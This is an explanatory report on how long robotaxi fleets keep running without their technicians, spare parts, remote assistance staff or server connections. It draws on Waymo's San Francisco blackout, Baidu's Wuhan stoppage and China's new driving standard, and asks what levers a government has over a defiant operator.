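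Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Set Up Afghans for Failure* describes how, as some aircraft stopped flying, crews flew the others harder, so those needed maintenance sooner. The formula ignores this effect. Sami Sadat, a former Afghan general, told SIGAR that 60 percent of the Black Hawks were out of action within months. But SIGAR also reports that Afghan staff took on more responsibility after the contractors began to leave, which delayed the collapse that American advisers had predicted. Robotaxi workers might also learn new jobs in an emergency, at least the simpler ones.

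### Spare parts

A fleet with plenty of mechanics can still run out of parts, and a foreign government may control the supply. By 2024, the drone maker Skydio had moved most of its component supply out of China but still got its batteries from a single Chinese provider, according to Engadget's *China sanctions US drone maker Skydio in ongoing trade war*. In October 2024, China sanctioned the company for selling drones to Taiwan, where its only customer was the fire service. In *China's Sanctions on Skydio*, chief executive Adam Bry told customers that the company had a substantial stock of batteries but would ration them to one per drone, and that he didn't expect new suppliers until spring 2025. China was still blocking the battery supply in February 2025, according to DroneXL.

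China's embargo slowed Skydio's customers down without stopping them, even though it targeted a single, well-chosen part. The battery rationing affected new deliveries, and a drone with only one battery has to wait on the ground while it charges, but customers could still fly the drones they already had.

Parts that seldom fail give a government even less leverage. Suppose each of 1,000 robotaxis needs a new roof sensor once every 1,000 days on average. The fleet uses one a day, so 90 spares last three months. After that, by the decay formula with an M of 1,000 days, half the cars would still have a working sensor almost two years later. Tyres wear out much sooner. If each set lasts six months and the cars are at different stages of wear, half the fleet needs new ones within three months. But tyres are ordinary goods with many sellers, so a government would find it hard to cut off the supply.

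### Who employs the technicians

Many of the people who look after Waymo's cars work for other companies. Waymo's *Partnering with TechForce to support the workforce behind fully autonomous ride-hailing* (2026) names Amerit, Avis Budget Group, Moove, Terawatt and Transdev among its partners for driving operations, fleet maintenance and electrical work. Transdev advertises almost all depot work, including charging, cleaning, troubleshooting and preparing vehicles. Avomo, part of the Moove group, runs Waymo's depots in Austin and Atlanta, according to AV Fleet Tech. Element's work for Waymo in San Diego includes coordinating maintenance, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

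Uber uses outside staff too. Hertz's job advertisement *Autonomous Vehicle Depot Operator* offers $25 an hour or more for someone in Mountain View, California, to charge, clean, inspect and position robotaxis for Uber's programme.

The contractor in Guillaud's article says that mechanics are the only workers at Waymo's San Francisco operation who don't work for an outside firm, and that they repair cars in a separate workshop. Avomo, however, handles maintenance in its two cities and has been hiring experienced car technicians, so the arrangement seems to vary.

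Where contractors do the work, Waymo can't order their employees to stay. A government could put pressure on Transdev, which also runs buses for American cities and could lose public contracts. But if Transdev withdrew its staff, only the depots it serves would be affected, and Waymo could look for another contractor.

A fleet operator could replace its daily workers quickly. Jalopnik reports that Transdev's depot workers get a week of training after orientation and earn $29 an hour. Many people also know the trade from having worked as drivers, and *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) describes former ride-hail drivers who now clean and service Waymo's cars. Mechanics who can repair and calibrate a self-driving car are harder to find, but a fleet can run longer without them.

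A government would find it harder to stop repairs at a large network of workshops than at a few depots. In 2021, Waymo arranged for the truck-leasing company Ryder to maintain its driverless trucks, with access to more than 500 workshops across the United States (Waymo, 2021). Waymo later stopped developing trucks, so the deal is little evidence of how its present fleet is maintained, but another trucking company could make a similar one.

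### When technicians refuse

Technicians can also refuse to repair robots because they object to what a fleet is doing. They can make that decision themselves, before any official has noticed a problem, whereas police who close a depot are carrying out a decision by the state.

In March 1974, Bob Fulton, an inspector at a Rolls-Royce engine repair factory in East Kilbride, Scotland, found that his next job was an engine from the Chilean air force, whose Hawker Hunter jets had attacked the presidential palace during the military coup six months earlier. The Herald recounts that Fulton and his colleague Stuart Barr refused to work on the engine, and the fitters joined them. Managers set the factory's eight Chilean engines apart so that normal work could continue, and from 1975 they rusted outside. In 1978 lorries took them away at night with a police escort.

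A Chilean general later said in a documentary about the boycott that for a time it had left the regime with no planes that could fly. That is one man's recollection, and a shortage of other parts might also have grounded the planes. But the boycott clearly kept eight engines out of use for four years. The workers had advantages that robotaxi staff may lack: they knew whose engines they were, their union branch backed them, and 4,500 people worked on the factory's shop floor. The Herald adds that current British employment law would make the same action impossible.

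Employers and governments can also plan for refusals. Lewis and Templar (2018), in *UK Personnel Supporting the Saudi Armed Forces*, publish extracts from a secret 1986 agreement between Britain and Saudi Arabia that commits British personnel to stay available to arm and support Saudi Tornado aircraft during a war, whether or not the war is lawful. Some technicians told the researchers that their employer, BAE Systems, had withdrawn staff from directly operational roles in squadrons fighting in Yemen, but not completely. Others who tried to report serious wrongdoing faced harassment from Saudi authorities and their employers.

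Whether workers would refuse to help misuse a robot fleet depends largely on what they can see. A mechanic asked to mount a weapon on a robotaxi would know something was wrong, but a worker plugging in an ordinary-looking car can't tell whether it will next carry a passenger or follow a judge home. Workers who charge the cars could still refuse if they learned about the plan from the news or colleagues. If they all refused, the cars would run out of power within hours, unless the operator had a few loyal employees to plug them in.

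Cleaners and mechanics could also refuse to work for a government that had seized their depot. Waymo is recruiting an engineer to automate exterior cleaning, sensor calibration and maintenance checks. Automating that work would leave fewer people able to refuse either the company or the government.

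## What do remote operators do, and what happens when they cannot answer?

If a robotaxi fleet lost its remote staff, each car would keep driving until it reached a situation its software could not handle, and then stop. Nobody outside the industry can calculate how soon half the fleet would stop, because seven American companies refused to tell a senator how often their vehicles need help. The best public evidence comes from San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's remote staff were working but could not keep up with requests for help.

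### How a car gets help

Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to the seven companies in February 2026. The replies from Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and from May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox describe how they organise the work. At Waymo, a request for remote assistance goes like this:

1. The car reaches an ambiguous situation and its driving system sends a request. It may do so as an extra check, even when it could confidently go on.
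2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent who has passed a test for that type of question. Some questions are as simple as whether the cabin is clean. Others call for a path around an obstacle.
3. The agent reviews the request and sends back a piece of information or a suggested path.
4. Meanwhile the car's software keeps working on the problem, and in the vast majority of cases it finds an answer before the agent does.
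5. If advice does arrive, the driving system checks it against what the sensors now detect. In one of Waymo's examples, a car put off taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to ride across it.
6. The agent goes back into a shared pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car.

According to Waymo's reply, the average request takes seconds, and agents don't watch particular cars between requests. A more senior group, the Event Response Team, deals with crashes, talks to the police and arranges towing.

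When a Motional car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops safely and sends remote staff its plan for getting through. They approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked area. In 2022, about 90 percent of Motional's remote sessions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026 only 6 percent did, because the cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. Better software can therefore make one kind of request much less common, but we can't tell from these percentages whether the total number of requests fell.

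Aurora says that a truck whose request goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. That protects other drivers, but it also interrupts the delivery. When the companies write that their vehicles can operate safely without remote staff, they mean that the vehicles won't crash, but they don't promise that the vehicles will finish their trips.

### Remote driving

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies whose staff can take over the driving. They can first try changing a car's route, restarting its systems or moving it a short distance forwards or backwards. According to Tesla's reply, if everything else fails, an operator may take direct control, but only once the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and may then drive it at no more than 10 miles per hour. Tesla uses this to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a field worker or the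 fire service.

On a fast road, a specially trained Waymo agent can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used this tool outside training.

A remote driver needs a much better data link than a remote assistant. In 300 milliseconds, a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 miles per hour and more than 5 metres at 40. A person steering at 40 with that delay would be reacting to a view from more than 5 metres back. A remote driver is also tied to one car for the whole drive, whereas an assistant can help dozens of cars in an hour. If a whole fleet's software failed, 70 remote drivers could move only 70 cars at a time.

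### What Markey's inquiry found

Markey's letter contained 14 questions. The first finding in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which his office published on 31 March 2026, was that the companies did not disclose how often their cars need help (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said it was not material to judging the system's performance, but it did say that better software had substantially reduced requests for help per mile. May Mobility argued that such numbers could mislead because companies measure them differently.

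Most companies were more open about delays. Data typically took between about 100 milliseconds (May Mobility) and 300 milliseconds (Motional) to travel from the car to the staff. Waymo gave 150 for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. May Mobility's worst case was 500 and Zoox's 333, while Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Markey's office treats the long delays as a safety risk, but its evidence is research on remote driving, and it acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. A long wait for a free agent affects a fleet's endurance far more than a delay of a quarter of a second.

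The inquiry also questioned the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Federal crash investigators had found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. This is a single case, but it shows that remote staff can cause a car to break the law without steering it. Markey plans legislation on where remote staff work, what qualifications they need and what companies must report.

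In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for its 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock would take roughly 300 people working 40 hours a week. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports that the fleet had grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 vehicles by October. If Waymo still had 70 agents on duty then, each covered about 60 cars.

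### When requests outnumber staff

Whether 70 agents are enough depends on how often the cars need help and how long each request takes. Multiplying the two gives the load, A, which is the number of agents whom the requests would keep busy without a break. Suppose that 3,000 cars each send one request an hour and that an agent needs 30 seconds to deal with it. Both rates are invented, since the real ones are secret. Then

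A = 3,000 × 30 ÷ 3,600 = 25 agents.

Requests don't arrive at even intervals, so a fleet with exactly 25 agents would soon have a queue. Call centres estimate the chance that a caller has to wait with a formula called Erlang C, after the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang. With N agents on duty,

chance of waiting = W ÷ (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(N−1)/(N−1)! + W),

where W = (A^N ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − A).

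The terms before the final W represent the situations in which at least one agent is free, and W represents those in which all of them are busy. The formula works only while A is smaller than N. For 70 agents it gives these results:

| Requests per car per hour | Load (agents) | Chance of waiting | Average wait, if there is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | almost none | under 1 second |
| 2 | 50 | 0.5% | 1.5 seconds |
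| 2.4 | 60 | 15% | 3 seconds |
| 2.6 | 65 | 44% | 6 seconds |
| 2.76 | 69 | 86% | 30 seconds |
| 3 | 75 | certain before long | keeps growing |

The agents cope easily with twice the normal number of requests. But when the load rises 6 percent, from 65 to 69, the average wait becomes five times as long. At three requests per car, 9,000 arrive each hour and the agents can answer only 8,400, so the queue keeps growing by 600 an hour. After one hour, a new request would wait more than four minutes.

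A real queue would stop growing sooner, because a car stopped to wait for an answer doesn't run into new problems. Once about 200 of the 3,000 cars are stuck, the other 2,800 send 8,400 requests an hour, which is as many as the agents can answer. Tripled requests would therefore stop only about 7 percent of this fleet. Stopping half of it would take 5.6 requests an hour from each moving car, or 2.8 if each request took a minute to answer.

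The same arithmetic makes it hard to stop a fleet by removing only some of its remote staff. At the normal rate of one request an hour, 13 agents could keep half of the 3,000 cars moving, so a government would have to remove more than four-fifths of the 70 agents to stop more than half the cars.

Erlang C assumes that requests are independent. That is reasonable on an ordinary day, when a closed lane in Phoenix has nothing to do with a double-parked van in Atlanta, but a disaster gives many cars the same problem at once. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020) developed a staffing method for requests that arrive in large batches. Their batches come mainly from a scheme in which a car simulates several possible futures and sends each to a different person, but they point out that disasters produce batches too. A single batch may be manageable, since 70 agents would finish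 800 simultaneous 30-second requests in about six minutes. The backlog gets much worse if the cars drive on and meet the same problem at the next junction.

Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, used the queueing formula Erlang C to estimate how many remote operators the United States would need if every car drove itself. He assumed each car would need five minutes of help every 397 hours of driving, based on how often Waymo's test cars disengaged in California in 2018. At that rate, 19,072 operators working in shifts could support all the driving in the country. But if every moving car in Boston needed a remote driver during an emergency lockdown, that city alone would need 147,000 at once. The 2018 rate is badly out of date, but even a large correction would not close the gap, because a team big enough for ordinary days is far smaller than the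 fleet.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, the substation fire described earlier knocked out many of San Francisco's traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can go, and waits until they reply.

According to the timeline Waymo (2026) later gave California's Public Utilities Commission, the first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began recalling some of them because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal and replies slowed. Some cars stood still at dark junctions and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking the cars or calling them back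 to their depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more, about two per car. After over 96 percent of these stops the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it manually after the others. Waymo points out that the total includes stops where a car was only stuck in traffic or waiting behind another vehicle. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

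The city's account is less favorable. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written also on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments, lists 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo near Natoma Street held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked Grant Avenue while a fire crew was on its way to a burning building. Firefighters had to move a third that was in their way at the substation fire. Seven of the incidents involved buses or trams, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes.

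During a power outage, emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road. Even when a company willingly stops its fleet, the streets don't clear immediately, and most of the incident reports reached the city between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

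Waymo was slow to explain the stalls. Experts first suspected that the outage had taken down the mobile network and cut the cars off from their staff. The company blamed the backlog instead, but at a hearing in January it still declined to say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the number of stops three weeks later. Tesla (2026) told the same commission that its cars had completed every ride that day. But Electrek points out that a person was driving each of those cars, so their record has little bearing on driverless fleets.

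### Was it a shortage of people?

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, told Fortune that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault, because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thinks the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

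Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote staff for such failures. She and Koopman also want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

Bryant Walker Smith, who writes on the law of automated driving at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for help has not reached a proper minimal risk condition. If so, he suggests, the industry's classification should put it a level lower, among cars that still need a person ready to take over. He also suspects that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than staff can handle, which could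 make delays keep growing beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Photographs from that evening show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Staff may have to free particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if their system treats each car separately.

Waymo's figures give Smith's suspicion some support. At 30 seconds for each of the 7,000 dark signals, the work would have taken 58 hours, or about five agents working throughout the 11-hour outage. Even if all 7,000 crossings had fallen within one hour, 70 agents could have managed them. The real load was certainly heavier. Confirmations may take longer than 30 seconds, the jams must have produced additional requests, and the same agents were serving several other cities on a Saturday evening. Perhaps only some of them had passed the test for this type of question. But the estimate is low enough that the number of agents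 was probably not the only problem.

Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a manager said the company had not cancelled trips immediately because it wanted riders to reach their destinations safely. Waymo had also relied on the electric utility's forecasts of when power would return, which turned out to be too optimistic. Its representatives said the surge in requests had also caused delays on the emergency hotline. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo has since set up a system for prioritising urgent problems and given hotline staff more training. Waymo refused to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote staff it has per car or when it would increase its capacity.

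Waymo's most important change is that it can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces requests about dark signals. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes the company's Chinmay Jain telling the hearing that in such an outage, cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. An automatic alert also warns managers when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner. Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can take robotaxis out of service when the staff have too much to do, which would help with surges of any kind.

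### How long a fleet lasts without remote staff

In San Francisco, Waymo stopped its own service while most of the stalled cars could still eventually drive on. The blackout therefore doesn't show how long a fleet could keep running if its owner wanted it to, or what would happen if no remote operators answered.

The formula for mechanical breakdowns also gives a rough estimate of how long a fleet would last without remote operators. If each car meets a problem it cannot solve alone once every M hours of driving, and then stays where it is, half of the fleet will have stopped after 0.69 × M hours. Suppose again that each car sends one request an hour. If the software would eventually solve nine out of ten requests by itself, M is 10 hours and the fleet's endurance is about 7 hours, much the same as without chargers. If it would solve 99 out of 100, M is 100 hours and the endurance is nearly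 three days of driving. Waymo says only that its software resolves "a vast majority" of requests, which fits either figure.

The number of unsolved problems will probably keep falling, but it isn't yet close to zero. In August 2026, Waymo's cars were still meeting situations they had no set response for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

A fleet might also stop sooner if a remote operator had to approve every departure, as in Wolf and colleagues' scheme. If no operator could answer, each car would be stuck the next time it came in to charge, however good its software was. Waymo's depot workers put cars back into automatic mode themselves, so its fleet may not have this weakness.

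A company could also reduce its dependence on remote staff by changing the software. Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days, and within three days of the blackout it was sending its cars an update to make them more decisive at dark signals. A company that had lost its remote staff could relax the rules for many other situations, so that its cars drove on where they now wait, but they would probably crash more often. Taxi companies would hesitate to do this because they have permits to protect, but a company that had already decided to defy the government might accept the risk. Remote staff are therefore a weaker choke point than Waymo's current practice suggests.

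Replacing the staff is slower. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days, and Waymo tests its agents separately on each type of request. But a company might need only a dozen or so people on duty to keep half its fleet moving, in which case it could ask its engineers to fill in.

Without any staff, cars near roadworks, crashes and crowds would stop first, and some would block others that could otherwise have continued. Cars on quiet, familiar streets might drive until their batteries ran out. A fleet deployed against a government would probably get stuck sooner than a taxi service, because police can close roads. Goodall notes that a single traffic cone or a strip of police tape may be enough to turn a self-driving car away, even with no officer present. Each closure could also lead to new requests for help, so officials could overload the remote staff without reaching their offices. This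 would work only as long as the company's software still treated cones as closing the road.

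## What happens when a fleet loses its servers or its network connection?

A fleet that loses contact with its servers may stop within a minute or keep driving for hours, depending mostly on a rule its operator wrote into the software. Such a rule caused around 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu to stop in traffic in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, according to Chinese press reports. A Chinese safety standard that takes effect in July 2027 will require cars to cope better on their own, which will also make it harder to stop a fleet by cutting its connection.

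### What runs in the car and what comes from outside

A self-driving car is driven by onboard computers. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Perception software identifies objects from camera, lidar and radar data, and prediction software estimates where they will move. Planning software then chooses a path, and control software turns that path into steering, acceleration and braking. Engineers keep all this software in the car because the car can't wait for a lost mobile connection to return before it brakes.

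The servers' work can wait longer. The table below gives rough estimates for a robotaxi whose software lets it keep driving without a connection.

| What comes from outside | Effect of losing it | When the loss matters |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch | The car gets no new passengers | At the end of the current trip |
| Logins and security certificates | The car may not start its driving system | At the next start, or when a certificate expires |
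| Fleet-wide commands | Staff can't recall the cars or keep them away from a fire | In the next emergency |
| Remote assistance | The car stays stuck if it can't solve a problem alone | Within hours or days |
| Map changes | The car meets roadworks that its map doesn't show | After days or weeks |
| Software updates | Known faults remain | After weeks or months |

A faulty map can stop a service at once, whereas an outdated one does little harm at first. Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, suspended operations in Wuhan in August 2024 because of a map fault, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a reprinted newspaper article.

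A car gets no reply to its messages whether the server or the network has failed, but the two failures affect different cars. A broken mobile mast cuts off the cars near it, and a car with SIM cards from two phone companies can switch to the other company's network. A failed server can affect every car that depends on it, in several cities at once, however good the reception is. Operators keep spare servers in other data centres, though a bad software update can disable the spares too.

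Other robots depend on the link to different degrees. A driverless truck must be able to drive without a connection because it crosses stretches of countryside with no mobile coverage. Many drones fly back to their launch point when they lose the signal. Warehouse robots often depend on a central computer to reserve floor space for them and prevent collisions, so they may have to stop within seconds if they lose contact with it.

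### Stopping or carrying on

Operators have to decide in advance what a car does when its connection fails. It can stop where it is, pull over and park, finish its trip, or drive back to the depot. Operators also choose how long the connection must be down before the car responds, since a car that stopped at every brief dropout would be useless.

The rule greatly affects how long a fleet can keep running. For example, a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 robotaxis is carrying passengers on 15-minute trips, with every car occupied, when the servers fail permanently.

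- If the cars stop after 30 seconds without a signal, the fleet's endurance is 30 seconds.
- If each car finishes its trip and then parks, half of them have parked after about seven and a half minutes.
- If the cars can continue to other destinations stored on board, they drive until their batteries run down or they meet a problem they can't solve. With the earlier assumptions about charge levels and requests for help, half of them stop after somewhere between four and a half and seven hours.

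The cars and their sensors are identical in all three cases. A taxi business would gain little from the last rule, because it can't send bookings to cars it can't reach. But someone who wanted the cars to block streets or patrol an area could load the destinations beforehand.

Operators have good reasons to make a disconnected car stop. Nobody can remotely check on its passengers, help it past an obstacle, or order it off the road if engineers discover a dangerous fault. Some regulators also want a person to supervise the cars. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, in force since October 2026, require one remote safety officer per car by default, though officials can relax this to one for every three cars. Waymo, by comparison, had one remote agent on duty for every 43 cars in February 2026. Under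 Shanghai's rules, a company that let disconnected cars keep driving would be running them without the supervision it had promised.

The argument against stopping is that a stationary car can endanger other people. Tandon and colleagues point out that a minimal risk condition makes the car less likely to hit something but doesn't guarantee that it will keep out of the way. They cite a self-driving car that reportedly blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas, until emergency workers moved the car by hand.

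Stops caused by a poor connection tend to come in groups. In 2022, Wired reported that nearly 60 cars belonging to Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, had lost contact with a company server and halted over a period of about 90 minutes. The following year, around 10 Cruise robotaxis stopped together in the city's North Beach neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets, according to Tandon and colleagues. Cruise blamed mobile data congestion from a music festival across the city.

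### The Wuhan stoppage

Wuhan is Apollo Go's largest fully driverless service area in China and covers 3,000 square kilometres. The city's traffic police began receiving reports of stopped robotaxis at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March, according to Spooky (2026), in *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese article published 100 days later, puts the number of affected cars at 80 to 100, while the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu gives at least 100.

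Many of the cars stopped on major roads, including the second and third ring roads, some on elevated sections. 凤凰网科技 reports several rear-end collisions with the stopped cars. Police said that nobody was injured and that all the passengers got out safely.

Passengers had very different experiences. One told Red Star News, in an interview quoted by FintecDaily, that his car jerked as it set off, turned a corner and stopped. He read on the screen that he should stay in his seat and that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so he pressed the SOS button. An agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and offered him a refund. He then opened the door and walked away.

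Another passenger pressed the emergency button several times, but the system cut off each call. He rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, and rescue staff still took a long time to arrive, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). A third passenger waited almost two hours on an elevated road until traffic police got them out. Spooky writes that some people could not open their doors and others were afraid to step out into heavy traffic.

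Baidu would have needed a large rescue team to do much better. Ten crews that each needed 20 minutes per car, including the drive, would have taken more than three hours to reach 100 cars. Shanghai now requires companies to send someone to an immobilised driverless test or demonstration vehicle within 15 minutes. A company can do that when one car breaks down, but not when 100 stop at once, unless it keeps dozens of crews waiting.

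Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day. China also stopped issuing new robotaxi licences, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). It allowed new licences again in July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026). In early July, most of the Wuhan cars were still under covers in out-of-the-way car parks. The service returned to three districts in August, mainly on roads away from the busy centre. In Caidian, one of those districts, users could place orders but waited a long time without getting a car.

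### Was it the cloud?

The police preliminarily attributed the stoppage to a system fault and said they were still investigating. According to the 100-day article by 凤凰网科技, the cars lost communication with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a programmed minimal-risk response of stopping on the spot.

Several details point to a fault in Baidu's own servers. The cars were on roads far apart, so a single broken mast can't have been the cause. The reports concern only Apollo Go's cars. At least one passenger could still reach an agent from his seat, which suggests the mobile network was not completely down, although emergency calls may use a separate connection. The agent who spoke of a network fault may have been repeating a script.

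According to FintecDaily, Baidu had not published a cause by 5 September 2026, nor had it explained what it changed before the cars returned. The city's transport bureau had promised on 2 April to publish the results of its own investigation. A lost connection is the most likely explanation, but nobody with access to the logs has publicly confirmed it, and a faulty command or update sent to all the cars could have produced the same scene. Apollo Go's updated terms of service, from 18 August, list network failures and interrupted communications among the known risks that passengers accept when they book.

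It is also unclear how much of the fleet stopped. Baidu had more than 400 cars in Wuhan in 2024, so the 100 that stopped may have been a minority, though many of the others were probably parked or charging at nine in the evening. The incident shows that a fault can halt many cars quickly, but not that every car would stop if someone deliberately cut the connection.

### What China's new standard requires

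On 30 July 2026, China published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory national standard for self-driving cars. According to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026), the standard covers Level 3 systems, which need a person ready to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't. Robotaxis are Level 4. TechNode notes that the final text includes rules on remote assistance.

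The most detailed accounts of those rules describe the draft that the industry ministry submitted for approval in June. According to 刘 (2026), in *从“证明能开”到“证明安全”！首部L3/L4级自动驾驶强制性国标报批*, the draft says a Level 4 system must not rely on remote assistance to drive and must carry out the whole driving task itself, even while someone is assisting it. 凤凰网科技 reports that if communication becomes unstable or remote assistance fails, the onboard system must find a reasonable response itself.

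After the final version of the standard came out, Sun Hang, who helped to draft it, said the minimal-risk rules are meant to make a Level 3 car move to the side of the road and stop where it doesn't obstruct traffic (唐, 2026, *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*). A Level 4 car has the more demanding task of reaching a safe area away from traffic. If the press account of Wuhan is right, the cars there did neither. Even a compliant car might struggle on an elevated road with no hard shoulder, where the nearest safe area may be several kilometres away.

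The standard will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027. The June draft gives already approved types another year, according to 贝壳财经's *自动驾驶新国标公示，要求系统应达到“合格驾驶人”水平* (2026), so companies may keep building cars to older designs until mid-2028.

DGITM's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), a French government document, accepts that a system may depend on remote intervention to operate safely, but the company then has to include that intervention in its safety case. So a French operator may be able to keep a dependence that a Chinese one has to remove.

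### A safer car is harder to cut off

As these accounts describe it, the Chinese standard does not require a disconnected car to finish its trip. The car could drive to a lay-by and park. A taxi service that lost its servers would therefore still stop, but with less disruption to everyone else.

The difference is larger for a government facing a company that refuses to obey. A car that can leave a busy ring road and find a safe place to park without help can probably also reach its destination. It stops only because it is programmed to, and the company can change the program. The standard is meant to protect passengers and other drivers, but it also makes cutting the network connection a less effective way to stop a fleet. This is an inference from the technical rules, since no government is known to have cut off a defiant robotaxi fleet.

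Cutting the connection has advantages for a state. From an office, phone companies can block a fleet's SIM cards in minutes without affecting any other customer, whereas shutting off an electricity feeder can black out a neighbourhood. If the fleet's servers are in the country, officials could instead order the data centre to disconnect them.

The operator can get around a block in several ways. It can fit SIM cards from another phone company or add satellite terminals, but somebody has to install them in every car. It can also use the wired internet connection at its depots, where cars that come in to charge once a day could download new maps and destinations and upload their data. The instructions would be up to a day old, which is too old for a taxi service but not for a patrol route.

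Cutting a fleet's connection is more likely to stop it if the company doesn't expect the cut. Cars that still have their ordinary software will follow its usual rule for a lost connection, which may be to stop at once. A company that expects the cut can send out a more permissive rule the day before. After the cut, the company can update only the cars that reach a depot. A threat or a long court case would give the company time to prepare.

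Cutting the connection also removes the quickest peaceful way to recall the cars. If the company's managers give in an hour later and order every car home, or officials persuade an engineer to do it, the cars can't receive the order. A government would have to decide whether it trusted the fleet more with a connection or without one.

### Manufacturers that can disable their machines

A manufacturer can sometimes stop a machine it sold years ago. Modern tractors, buses and cars contain a modem that reports their location and condition, and in some of them the modem can also receive a command that prevents the engine or motor from starting.

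In the best-known case, CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had taken 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and moved some of them more than 1,000 kilometres to Chechnya. A local businessman told CNN that the dealership's staff had tracked the machines by GPS and that someone had locked the combine harvesters remotely, so the thieves could not start them. He also said the thieves were looking for experts to remove the lock and could still sell the harvesters for parts.

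In 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in the Oslo area, found that the Chinese manufacturer Yutong could in theory remotely stop one of its electric buses or make it unusable. Ruter had tested a new Yutong bus and an older Dutch one in a facility inside a mountain, where it could isolate them from outside signals. Yutong had access over the mobile network to the system that controls its bus's battery and power supply, while the Dutch bus could not receive remote updates. Ruter found no sign that Yutong had misused its access, and the manufacturer said it used the connection for maintenance. Ruter also said it could disconnect the Yutong bus from the internet fairly easily, because all the traffic passed through one point.

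Both locks depend on a command getting through, so someone who removes the modem or blocks its signal beforehand can keep the machine running. A machine designed to require regular approval instead stops when the approvals no longer arrive.

Suppose every robotaxi in a fleet needs a digital permit that lasts 24 hours, and renews it every hour while connected. Each connected robotaxi then always has at least 23 hours left on its permit. If the issuer stops renewing permits, the whole fleet stops about a day later, even if the operator blocks the signal. An accidental server failure of less than 23 hours doesn't stop any of them. Shorter permits would let the issuer stop the fleet sooner, but shorter server failures would also stop it, and permits that lasted only a minute would risk a repeat of what happened in Wuhan.

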